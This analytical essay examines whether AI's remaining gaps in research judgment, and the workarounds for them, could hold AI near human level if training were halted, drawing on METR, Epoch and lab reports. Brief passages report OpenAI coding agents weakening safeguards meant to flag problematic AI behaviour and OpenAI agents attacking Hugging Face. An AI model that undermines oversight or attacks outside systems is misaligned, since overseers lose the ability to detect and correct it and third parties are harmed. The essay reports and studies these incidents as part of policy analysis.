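A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and still make a good case that AI has become superb at the part of research that comes after somebody has had the defining idea. People posed the questions, in 1859, 1939 and 1999. They had also spent decades working out which partial results would matter and recording the methods that failed. A model that has read all this can combine more of it than any person could, in a field where a computer can confirm the answer. None of that requires the ability to see that a field is asking the wrong question.

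Fortnow holds a related position on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 4, 2026), he writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes P versus NP needs techniques AI won't find on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that he failed to imagine it finding the proofs.

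People have failed to settle P versus NP for more than fifty years, so AI's failure so far is weak evidence that it especially lacks originality. Predictions of this kind also have a poor record. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035. Herbst (2026) reports in *167 Years, Then a Week* that on November 23, less than three weeks after Fortnow's post, Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP.

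The complaint that AI only combines known methods would also apply to most mathematicians. Few of them have ever had a new idea if reusing a trick in a surprising place doesn't count as one. Sauer repeats an old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

The 2026 results don't address the point about questions, because nobody asked models to find one. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) invites people to use AI to deepen their understanding of a known problem, but a person chose that problem too. A fair test would have mathematicians and models each propose conjectures and definitions in the same field, hide who proposed what, and see a few years later which ones other researchers had taken up. Part of this has become much easier, because a model that can settle a well-posed conjecture in an afternoon can quickly weed out the proposals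 that are false or trivial, leaving people to decide which of the others are interesting.

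## Working around the gaps without retraining

By late 2026, a model could help prove a famous conjecture but was only slightly better than chance at choosing between two research proposals. At least three explanations fit this contrast, and their predictions differ.

The feedback explanation is that models get little practice at judgments that take months to prove right or wrong, because companies mostly reward them in training for results a program can check. If this is the cause, models should do worst where checks are slow or missing, even when they have all the relevant facts.

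According to the missing-context explanation, the model fails because it lacks facts that employees know but nobody has written down. An engineer at the battery company, for example, may know that the humidity sensor runs on universal time. If this explanation is right, the model should do as well as the engineer once it has those facts, and a capable outsider who lacks them should do as badly as the model does now.

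The fixed-weights explanation is that models stop learning when training ends. An employee who mixes up two batches of cells in March is less likely to do it again in April, whereas the model starts both jobs with the same weights. The employee might therefore perform as well as the model on the first day and better after practice.

### Does missing feedback explain the gaps?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are founding a research nonprofit, STABL, which will regularly test whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

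The rejections are evidence of a gap, though reviewers reject plenty of human papers too. But the rejections don't show that the gap is growing, which depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose models go from 50 to 90 percent on checkable tasks and from 10 to 40 percent on open-ended ones. The gap has grown from 40 points to 50, but the ratio between the success rates has fallen from 5 to 2.25. METR's ratings of models' evaluation designs showed that open-ended work is improving too.

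OpenAI's records of its own agents fit the feedback explanation poorly. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, the agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing serving code. A program can check much of that code by comparing its output with that of a slower version known to be correct and timing both. A judgment about whether an unusual fluctuation in a training run matters is harder to check, so the feedback explanation seems to predict the opposite order.

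One can defend the explanation by adding that training needs checks that are easy to repeat many times. Serving code may pass every test on one machine and fail when thousands of people use it at once, and a company can't easily recreate that situation millions of times for a model to practice in. This defense is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because one can claim that the right check was too hard to repeat for almost any failure.

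The two kinds of work also differ in other ways. Most training runs may be healthy most of the time, so an agent that always reported "no problem" would often be right. Serving code has to fit systems that other teams maintain, so missing context could explain some of the low rate. Serving code may also take longer to write, but length is unlikely to be the whole reason, since agents finished 35 percent of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group in October. OpenAI would have to compare tasks of equal length and difficulty to separate these causes.

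The best support for the feedback explanation is that, after training on journals' publication decisions, Gong, Li and Zhou's models sorted research pitches better than human experts did. The extra training gave the models the kind of feedback that ordinary training lacks, but no unwritten knowledge about any particular pitch.

### What missing context explains

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three tests of office and freelance work. GDPval supplies only the information a task requires, and in February the best model's work matched or beat a professional's 74 percent of the time. In APEX-Agents, which covers tasks in banking, consulting and law, the relevant files are mixed in with duplicates and unrelated projects, and the best score was 30 percent.

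The third test, the Remote Labor Index, weakens this evidence for the importance of context. It also supplies only the necessary information, for freelance projects such as animating a pair of earbuds, but the best model managed just 4 percent, so complete information was not enough. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average, and most call for visual work, which models did badly. The scores are too old to describe current models, and none of the three tests includes a company's general policies or lets the model discuss the job with the client.

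Writing down missing context should help if its absence is the main problem, and OpenAI tried this with guides that showed its models the right way to do things inside the company. According to Bu Shuqing of Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that some of these guides were a net negative for GPT-6 Astra, which found better ways of working than the ones they prescribed. He compared them to training wheels. This is an executive's anecdote from just before a product launch, and the guides described methods rather than facts. A model that doesn't need advice on how to debug a program can still need to know which customer the program is for.

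Missing context also doesn't explain well why models do worse on some fully specified tasks than on others. TASTE's proposals and the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* are both written out in full, yet Claude Fable 5 reached only 60 percent on the first, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 on the second. How easily answers can be checked fits that difference better. Context probably matters more in everyday office work, where models have to guess what a client wants. A company could find out how much by giving a capable outsider the same files as the model. If the outsider failed just as often, the problem would lie in the files.

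### More computation

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still let it work for longer. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how performance changes with the token budget, the total amount of text an agent may process before it has to stop. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that an agent can use a larger budget for one long attempt, which gives it time to explore and fix mistakes, or for several separate attempts.

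Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25 percent. On mathematical and academic questions, the gain was about 22 percent by 5 million tokens. In AISI's own narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

The effect on task length was larger. The best current models had an 80 percent time horizon of roughly 2 hours on the cybersecurity tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grew sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, so each doubling of the horizon took about 2.9 times the tokens.

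*The Last Ones*, a simulated network that an agent must break into, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If every token cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's output, about $50 per million, a successful run at that budget would cost $1,500, or $75 per hour of the expert's time. The true price is probably much lower because agents mostly process earlier text that they reread, though failed runs also cost money.

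Longer tasks need more tokens, but it is unclear how many more. AISI found that the minimum number grows as the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A week's work, 40 times as long as an hour's, would then need 13 to 40 times the tokens. But AISI also gives rough figures of millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work, a far steeper rise.

More computation does not help every model or task. In an earlier study with the company Irregular, AISI found that many older models quickly stopped improving because they lost track of their work or could not recover from failures. Since November 2025, newer models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger, so the benefit of extra computation depends on better weights. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI says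 extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

The results on judgment are mixed. Extra effort raised Fable 5's score on TASTE but did not reliably help the other models. The results on silent errors are better, with Claude Opus 5.5 making gains when it used the faulty heat simulator.

A better scaffold can also improve a model's results. Import AI (2026) reports scores on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent by itself and 44.7 percent in a research scaffold called Locus. With the scaffold, it beat Fable 5, a stronger model that scored 41.8 percent without Locus. Some of the gain could come from extra computation rather than the scaffold's design. The task also suits scaffolding, because the agent can measure the open-weight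 model after every change.

### Many attempts and the need for a judge

When a program can recognize a correct result, a developer can run the model many times and keep an attempt that passes. This helps more when the attempts differ. In METR's repeated runs on one group of tasks, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate was about 50 percent, and keeping the best of six runs would raise that to about two-thirds. If it had instead had an even chance on every task, six independent runs would have raised the rate to 98 percent.

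Without such a program, someone has to choose among the attempts. Suppose a model writes k research proposals whose true merit varies in a bell curve, and a judge picks the one it rates highest. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and true merit, the chosen proposal is on average better than a typical one by

ρ × mₖ

standard deviations, where mₖ is the average height of the best of k random draws from a bell curve. It is 1.03 for four draws and 2.51 for a hundred. When the judge compares two random proposals, it picks the better one with probability

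a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Fable 5's 60 percent on TASTE corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.31 between judged and actual quality, and the researchers' 77 percent to ρ = 0.75. Fable 5 would gain 0.31 × 2.51 = 0.78 standard deviations over the average proposal by choosing from a hundred. A researcher would gain about as much, 0.75 × 1.03 = 0.77, by choosing from four, so Fable 5's 96 extra proposals would only make up for its weaker judgment.

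The calculation treats the researchers' preferences as the truth, and TASTE's pairs were easier to tell apart than random ones, so both correlations are probably too high. Even so, the benefit of generating more attempts depends on how well the best one can be chosen, so extra attempts don't close a gap in judgment.

When the judge picks the highest-rated of a hundred proposals, the rating also overstates the winner's merit. The winner's rating is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its true merit is only 0.78 above. The weaker the judge, the more of that high rating is due to the judge's mistakes.

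Hiring a better judge is expensive. TASTE's researchers spent ten minutes on each proposal, and at that rate a person would need almost 17 hours to read a hundred. Another copy of the model that wrote the proposals costs less but tends to miss the same flaws.

Repeated attempts also don't always test different ideas. In a board game that Epoch AI uses as a test, players choose a deck of cards from 32 broad types before each game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that agents spent between half and all of their practice games on a single type, although the best deck may be worth twice as much as the worst. Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1.

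### Notes in place of learning

Earthborne Rangers is the clearest test of whether fixed weights prevent learning on the job. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. In Epoch's version, EBR-bench, 21 of these objectives count. One game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized how to win it.

An agent normally plays ten games, and its score is the better of the last two. All ten don't fit in its context, so the software replaces the text with a summary when it gets too long, and the agent has to write down any specifics it will need later. The weights never change, so any improvement in the later games has to come from the notes and summaries.

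In July, Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve even over 30 games and stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. Their main trouble was fatigue, the game's form of damage. It removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost 2.1 cards a round and got about 7.7 rounds a day, not much better than the 5.3 from random play.

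Poor notes were only part of the reason. When Epoch gave the agents an experienced player's advice, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later step-by-step guide helped more, so the models could use good notes to some extent but needed them to be very detailed.

By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October. The best human participant had used the same card. Epoch then banned the card because it let players bypass much of the strategy the test is supposed to measure. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models now average above the median human and occasionally match the top one. For the human figures, Epoch recruited 13 people through personal and professional contacts and let them play for up to 60 hours.

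A high score could just mean that a model plays well from the start. To isolate learning, Epoch compared each model's result after ten games with its result when it had only two. Both results are the better of two games, so luck inflates them equally. Before August, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3.

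These gains count against the strong form of the fixed-weights explanation, since a model with unchanged weights did improve with practice. A weaker form is still reasonable. In Epoch's experiments, which ended in September, playing eighteen games helped little more than playing ten, whereas people can take dozens of games to master the same game. Models also became better at taking notes because companies released new models with better weights.

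The quality of an agent's notes matters a good deal. An outside audit of EBR-bench in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether they do this unprompted. A company that only wanted good results could add this step to its scaffold. Newer models may need this step less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, in unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra invented a compact shorthand for object positions, the rules and its unfinished plans.

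Both tests are games with a definite score. In ordinary work, a model may write down the wrong lesson. If the battery laboratory's model had noted "moisture ruled out" before anyone found the eight-hour clock error, every later session would have started from that mistake. Research on this kind of learning is also new. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues wrote in *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) that no high-quality benchmark for it existed.

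### Human direction

AI companies most often work around these gaps by having a person make the decisions that models make badly. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In interviews with the company, staff criticized agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

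Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of its examples, Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it.

Nobody has published how long people spend on these decisions, but OpenAI's figures give an upper limit. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only directing agents would spend 84 minutes on each eight hours of agent time. The real figure must be lower, since researchers also do other things. These figures don't measure how useful the agents' work was.

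Stepping in when a model fails can take a person very little time. Suppose a person has to help with 65 percent of six-hour tasks, as OpenAI's October success rate for long tasks implies, and spends 20 minutes each time. That averages 13 minutes per task, or under 4 percent of the time the person would need to do the work alone. If the person also spends an hour reviewing each result, the share rises to about 20 percent, most of it spent on review.

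Checking can also miss errors. OpenAI released its mathematical results on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A person who directs agents also needs to see what they are doing. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

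At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Still, in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. None of these figures measures how much better a person and an agent do together than either does alone. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some agents get a fixed number of minutes of expert advice and others get none.

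The table shows how the four remedies apply to the five gaps. "Measured" marks a reported result that bears directly on the remedy, and "conjecture" marks an inference.

| Gap | More computation | Many attempts with selection | Memory and notes | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Conjecture: little help if only the client knows the aim | Conjecture: little help, since the client must still choose | Conjecture: useful for recording a client's preferences | Measured in one case: comments on a draft article fixed some faults and led to new ones |
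| Choosing an approach | Measured: Fable 5 rose from 48 to 60 percent on TASTE; most models did not reliably gain | Conjecture: a weak judge wastes most of the extra attempts | Measured: examples of past judgments helped some models on TASTE and hurt others | Conjecture: large help, since researchers scored 77 percent on TASTE |
| Carrying out a long plan | Measured: horizon up from about 2 to 14 hours on security tasks | Measured in part: GPT-5 failed a third of one group of tasks on every run | Measured: up to 5 more objectives out of 21 on EBR-bench | Measured in part: people stepped in on over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks |
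| Noticing errors | Measured: Opus 5.5's reliable ranges rose from 62 to 97 percent with a faulty simulator | Conjecture: little help when a model repeats its own mistake | Conjecture: may preserve a mistake as well as a lesson | Conjecture: large help, but slow and costly |
| Producing a new idea | Conjecture: helps mainly where a program can check the result | Measured on a 2024 model: only about 200 of 4,000 ideas were distinct | Conjecture: keeps a model from retrying failed ideas | Conjecture: large help when an expert steers the model, as Alpöge steered Claude |

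## Whether the gaps can keep AI at a human level

If governments stopped all training of new models tomorrow, people would still have today's models, but could improve them only through elicitation, which means getting more out of a model without changing its weights. One might hope that the remaining gaps would then keep AI near human level almost by themselves. Even with good tools, models fall short of skilled people at formulating problems, judging approaches and recognizing their own errors. The argument is that AI can't get far beyond human level without these skills, and that the workarounds are too weak or too expensive to replace them.

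Prominent calls for a slowdown rely on restraint rather than on capability gaps. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, depends on a verified deal between the United States and China. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called on the industry to slow down. The gaps still matter to all of these proposals, because an agreement is easier to enforce if people can't make existing models much more capable.

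### What fixed weights rule out

Almost by definition, a model with fixed weights improves only through elicitation, but elicitation can improve it a lot. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, giving the best models 20 times as many tokens made their time horizon seven times as long.

A halt in training would also free computing power, and the owners of the idle chips would probably use many of them to run existing models for longer and in greater numbers. OpenAI saw a similar shift on a small scale in August, when early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities led it to restrict work on the model to its more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI calculates that the increase made up for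 about 85 percent of the drop. A single week at one company is a small sample, but a general halt would leave far more chips idle.

Someone would also have to keep the models' weights fixed. Gong, Li and Zhou used further training to teach models to sort research pitches. Such training takes far less computation than building a large model from scratch, so an agreement that banned only the largest training runs would still let people work on the judgment gap.

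### Which gaps the argument can still use

As of December 2026, the evidence for a gap is strongest for formulating problems and choosing between research directions. No model met the employee standard in Epoch AI's November tests, and the best model on TASTE fell well short of the researchers.

The evidence that AI will plateau at a human level is weaker for the other skills. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human experts on TasteVal, and two other models gave reliable answers despite a faulty simulator. Someone who expects a plateau can therefore still point to weakness in choosing problems, but not to a general inability to choose experiments or notice errors.

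### Amdahl's law

Even a large gap in judgment doesn't necessarily prevent a large gain in speed. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in the 1960s about computers with many processors, which can't finish a job in less time than it takes to run the part that has to be done in sequence.

Suppose a research project takes one year, and AI can do a share f of the work s times as fast. That share now takes f/s of a year, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

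1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80 percent of the battery laboratory's work 20 times as fast, the project speeds up by 1/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 4.2 times. Even if AI did its share instantly, the people would still need a fifth of a year for theirs, so the speedup could not exceed 5 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI is 20 times as fast | Limit if AI is infinitely fast |
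|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 4.2 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95 percent | 10.3 | 20 |

When 80 percent of the work is sped up 20 times, the 20 percent that humans do takes up 83 percent of the shortened project's time (0.2/0.24). OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate in its own research to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

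The gaps therefore limit the gain but still allow a large one. A laboratory that does four years of work in one year does much more than the same people could alone, even if its AI never chooses which problems to work on. Plan A allows for a gain of this kind.

A defender could answer that "beyond human level" refers to the quality of ideas, not their speed. But the mathematics of 2026 counts against this answer too, because models contributed to results that nobody had managed without them. People had chosen the questions, so in mathematics, at least, the models didn't need to be good at formulating problems.

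The formula assumes that AI leaves the amount of work unchanged, which is unlikely because people have to review what agents produce. If they spend one hour on review for every six hours of work that AI takes over, the project in the example takes 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.8/6 = 0.37 of a year, and the speedup falls from 4.2 to 2.7.

Fast execution can also make up for poor judgment. In the earlier example of choosing between two directions, the weaker judge needed about 27 percent more trials than the better one, which hardly matters if AI runs each trial 20 times as fast. The extra trials matter a lot when each one requires charging a battery for months or using thousands of chips.

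### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research despite the gaps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

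METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR is unsure how well this progress carries over to other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) made the broader claim that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

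The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Many of the benchmarks behind the index are getting too easy for the newest models.

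METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of that rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so the public can't see whether a shortage of good judgment was already holding research back. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member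 declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". If both findings are right, progress nearly doubled while AI still depended on people for the most important work. This is strong evidence against the claim that the gaps prevent a large acceleration, but not against the weaker claim that they limit its size.

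### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computation for training and researchers find methods that get more out of it. If both have contributed equally and computation keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If computation has contributed half as much as methods, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast.

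To find better methods, researchers need computation for experiments as well as their own labor. In a simple economic model that gives both the same importance, the pace is proportional to

√(labor × experiment computation)

If computation for experiments stays the same, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times the labor. Because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration came from AI, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her guess for the current speedup of labor to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, so this only modestly supports her guess.

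Other estimates of the labor speedup needed to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses fivefold, and gives about eightfold as the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had estimated about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it was then observing.

By Amdahl's law, all these numbers require AI to speed up at least 1 − 1/L of the work for labor to speed up L times. That is 80 percent for a fivefold speedup, 90 percent for tenfold and 97.5 percent for 40-fold. If Cotra is right, at most a tenth of the original work at Anthropic still goes at its old pace.

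### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's own estimate of automation is a useful check on that conclusion. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index behind the company's claim that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on Epoch's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

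Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the measured work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, but it used its own models for the ratings, so an outside sample would make the 26 percent figure more convincing.

If the work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else went at its old pace, labor would speed up by only 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. Most of any larger gain must therefore come from work that people and Claude do together. Suppose Claude makes the work it leads 20 times as fast and another 64 percent three times as fast, and does nothing for the last 10 percent. The work then takes

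0.26/20 + 0.64/3 + 0.10 = 0.33

of its former time, so labor speeds up about threefold. Getting to ten times would require a much larger gain from collaboration, along with some speedup of the last tenth. Claude's share has probably grown since August, but the calculation is still a reason to doubt that Anthropic's researchers already work ten times as fast. If they don't, then either doubling progress takes less labor than Cotra thinks or AI has sped it up less than METR estimates.

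### Agent use and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures show that activity can grow much faster than results. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds about the same rate of growth. The Rundown AI reports that agents' running time per researcher also rose elevenfold.

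Nobody has reported anything close to an elevenfold increase in progress. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind these numbers because research has many bottlenecks. It also tracks the number of experiments per person who runs them, which is closer to a measure of actual research. That number reached its highest level in August, in records going back to January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

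If experiments per person leveled off while agent use kept rising, that would be good evidence of a bottleneck, but it wouldn't show which one. A shortage of chips would have the same effect as a shortage of ideas worth testing, and researchers with better judgment might run fewer experiments because they choose them well. To identify the cause, OpenAI would have to compare teams with plenty of computing power to teams without it, and track how many experiments led to changes in its models.

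The cost supports the claim that workarounds have limits. If the median researcher's use kept doubling every month, it would cost almost $10 million a day by October 2027. No company could pay that for each of its researchers, so either growth must slow or prices must fall steeply.

### Human level is not a single point

Models are already far better than people at some things and worse at others. Pachocki regards them as superhuman at breaking into computer systems, but they are mediocre judges of research proposals. An agreement that allowed training until models matched people at every skill would permit dangerous abilities long before models reached that point. Banning any model that surpassed people at even one skill would rule out nearly all of them.

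An agreement could instead base its limit on the abilities that make AI hard to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does this by calling for a halt before any system can automate AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a related threshold, which depends on whether progress has become twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and whether the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research.

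Even a threshold this specific is hard to apply. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's public findings, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If specialists with so much access to one cooperative company can't agree on whether it has crossed a threshold,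 inspectors would find it even harder to verify a limit in two rival countries.

### People can supply the missing judgment

A company's staff can make up for gaps in the models it uses. Researchers can choose the problems, let agents work on them, and step in when something goes wrong. The speedup of 4.2 in the battery example is already based on this arrangement, since people do the remaining fifth of the work.

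A defender of the plateau can reply that human judgment is scarce. A company can start a thousand more agents in an afternoon, but it takes years to train a good researcher. Human attention is already limited in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. IT之家 reports that automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them go to a person.

The scarcity also makes a faster pace harder to sustain. As easy ideas run out, each improvement takes more labor than the last. Cotra notes that the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. If the models' weights were fixed, that contribution could rise only through better elicitation and more copies. Human direction would then bring a large gain that fades as research gets harder, rather than ever faster progress. This is perhaps the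 best reason to think a halt in training would accomplish a good deal even if people kept improving the models' tools.

### The next training run

If training continues, the gaps may not last long. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation starts from Anthropic's own index, which was under 1 percent in February, so it covers a short and unusually steep period.

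Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, may be less than a year away. He also allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as he notes, so the fact that he sees none is weaker evidence than it sounds.

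Recent forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. One miss doesn't show that the next forecast will also be too slow. But a policy that depended on the gaps would need some reason to expect them to last through several new generations of models, and the record gives little. Better weights took models from well behind the best experts on TasteVal to well ahead of them within about a year.

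Keeping AI at a human level would therefore depend on restraint rather than on the gaps. OpenAI showed in July that a company can stop, at least briefly. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some other workloads soon resumed under tighter controls. A ten-year pause would have to survive commercial and military rivalry, which a two-week pause inside one company didn't test. Mowshowitz thinks that companies could choose to stop or that others could stop them, but he doesn't expect the problem to solve itself.

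The gaps could still make restraint easier. If a group secretly trained a somewhat better model during a pause, it would gain less if the model still needed people to choose its problems. Inspectors would then have more time to find the model.

### When the last gap closes late

A gap that holds back a whole process can cause a jump when it finally closes. Suppose AI does 90 percent of research 100 times as fast, and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by

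1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

If AI does nine tenths of research work 100 times as fast as people, and people do the rest, research is about nine times as fast overall. If a new model also does the last tenth at that speed, research becomes 100 times as fast, nearly eleven times the previous pace, so a plateau that had looked steady for years could end within one training run.

The jump would probably be smaller in practice, because experiments need computation as well as labor. In Cotra's simple model, where the two matter equally, eleven times the labor with the same chips makes research only about 3.3 times as fast. METR's ratings of models' evaluation designs also suggest that the last gap may close gradually.

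But better judgment can do more than save people's time. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats research taste as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. This value rises by a factor of about 3.7 for every three standard deviations of skill within the human range. If that rate held beyond the human range, a system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get 3.7³, or about 50 times, as much value from the same experiments. The developers include limits that lower this figure, and their evidence for the rate within the human range includes a survey of only 12 people. Nobody knows whether ideas 50 times as good exist. Even so, an AI that matched the best researchers could bring a large gain without extra chips, in addition to saving time.

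Cotra is concerned about a related kind of compounding, where faster progress produces better models and these speed up progress again. A simple extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. A halt in training would break the loop, because better methods would not go into a new model. But the methods would still accumulate in notebooks and code, so the first company to resume training after a long pause might put many years of improvements into a single model. An agreement could guard against this by requiring companies to resume in small steps, or by limiting research on training methods as well as training itself, though limits on research would be much harder to verify.

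### The same gaps in alignment research

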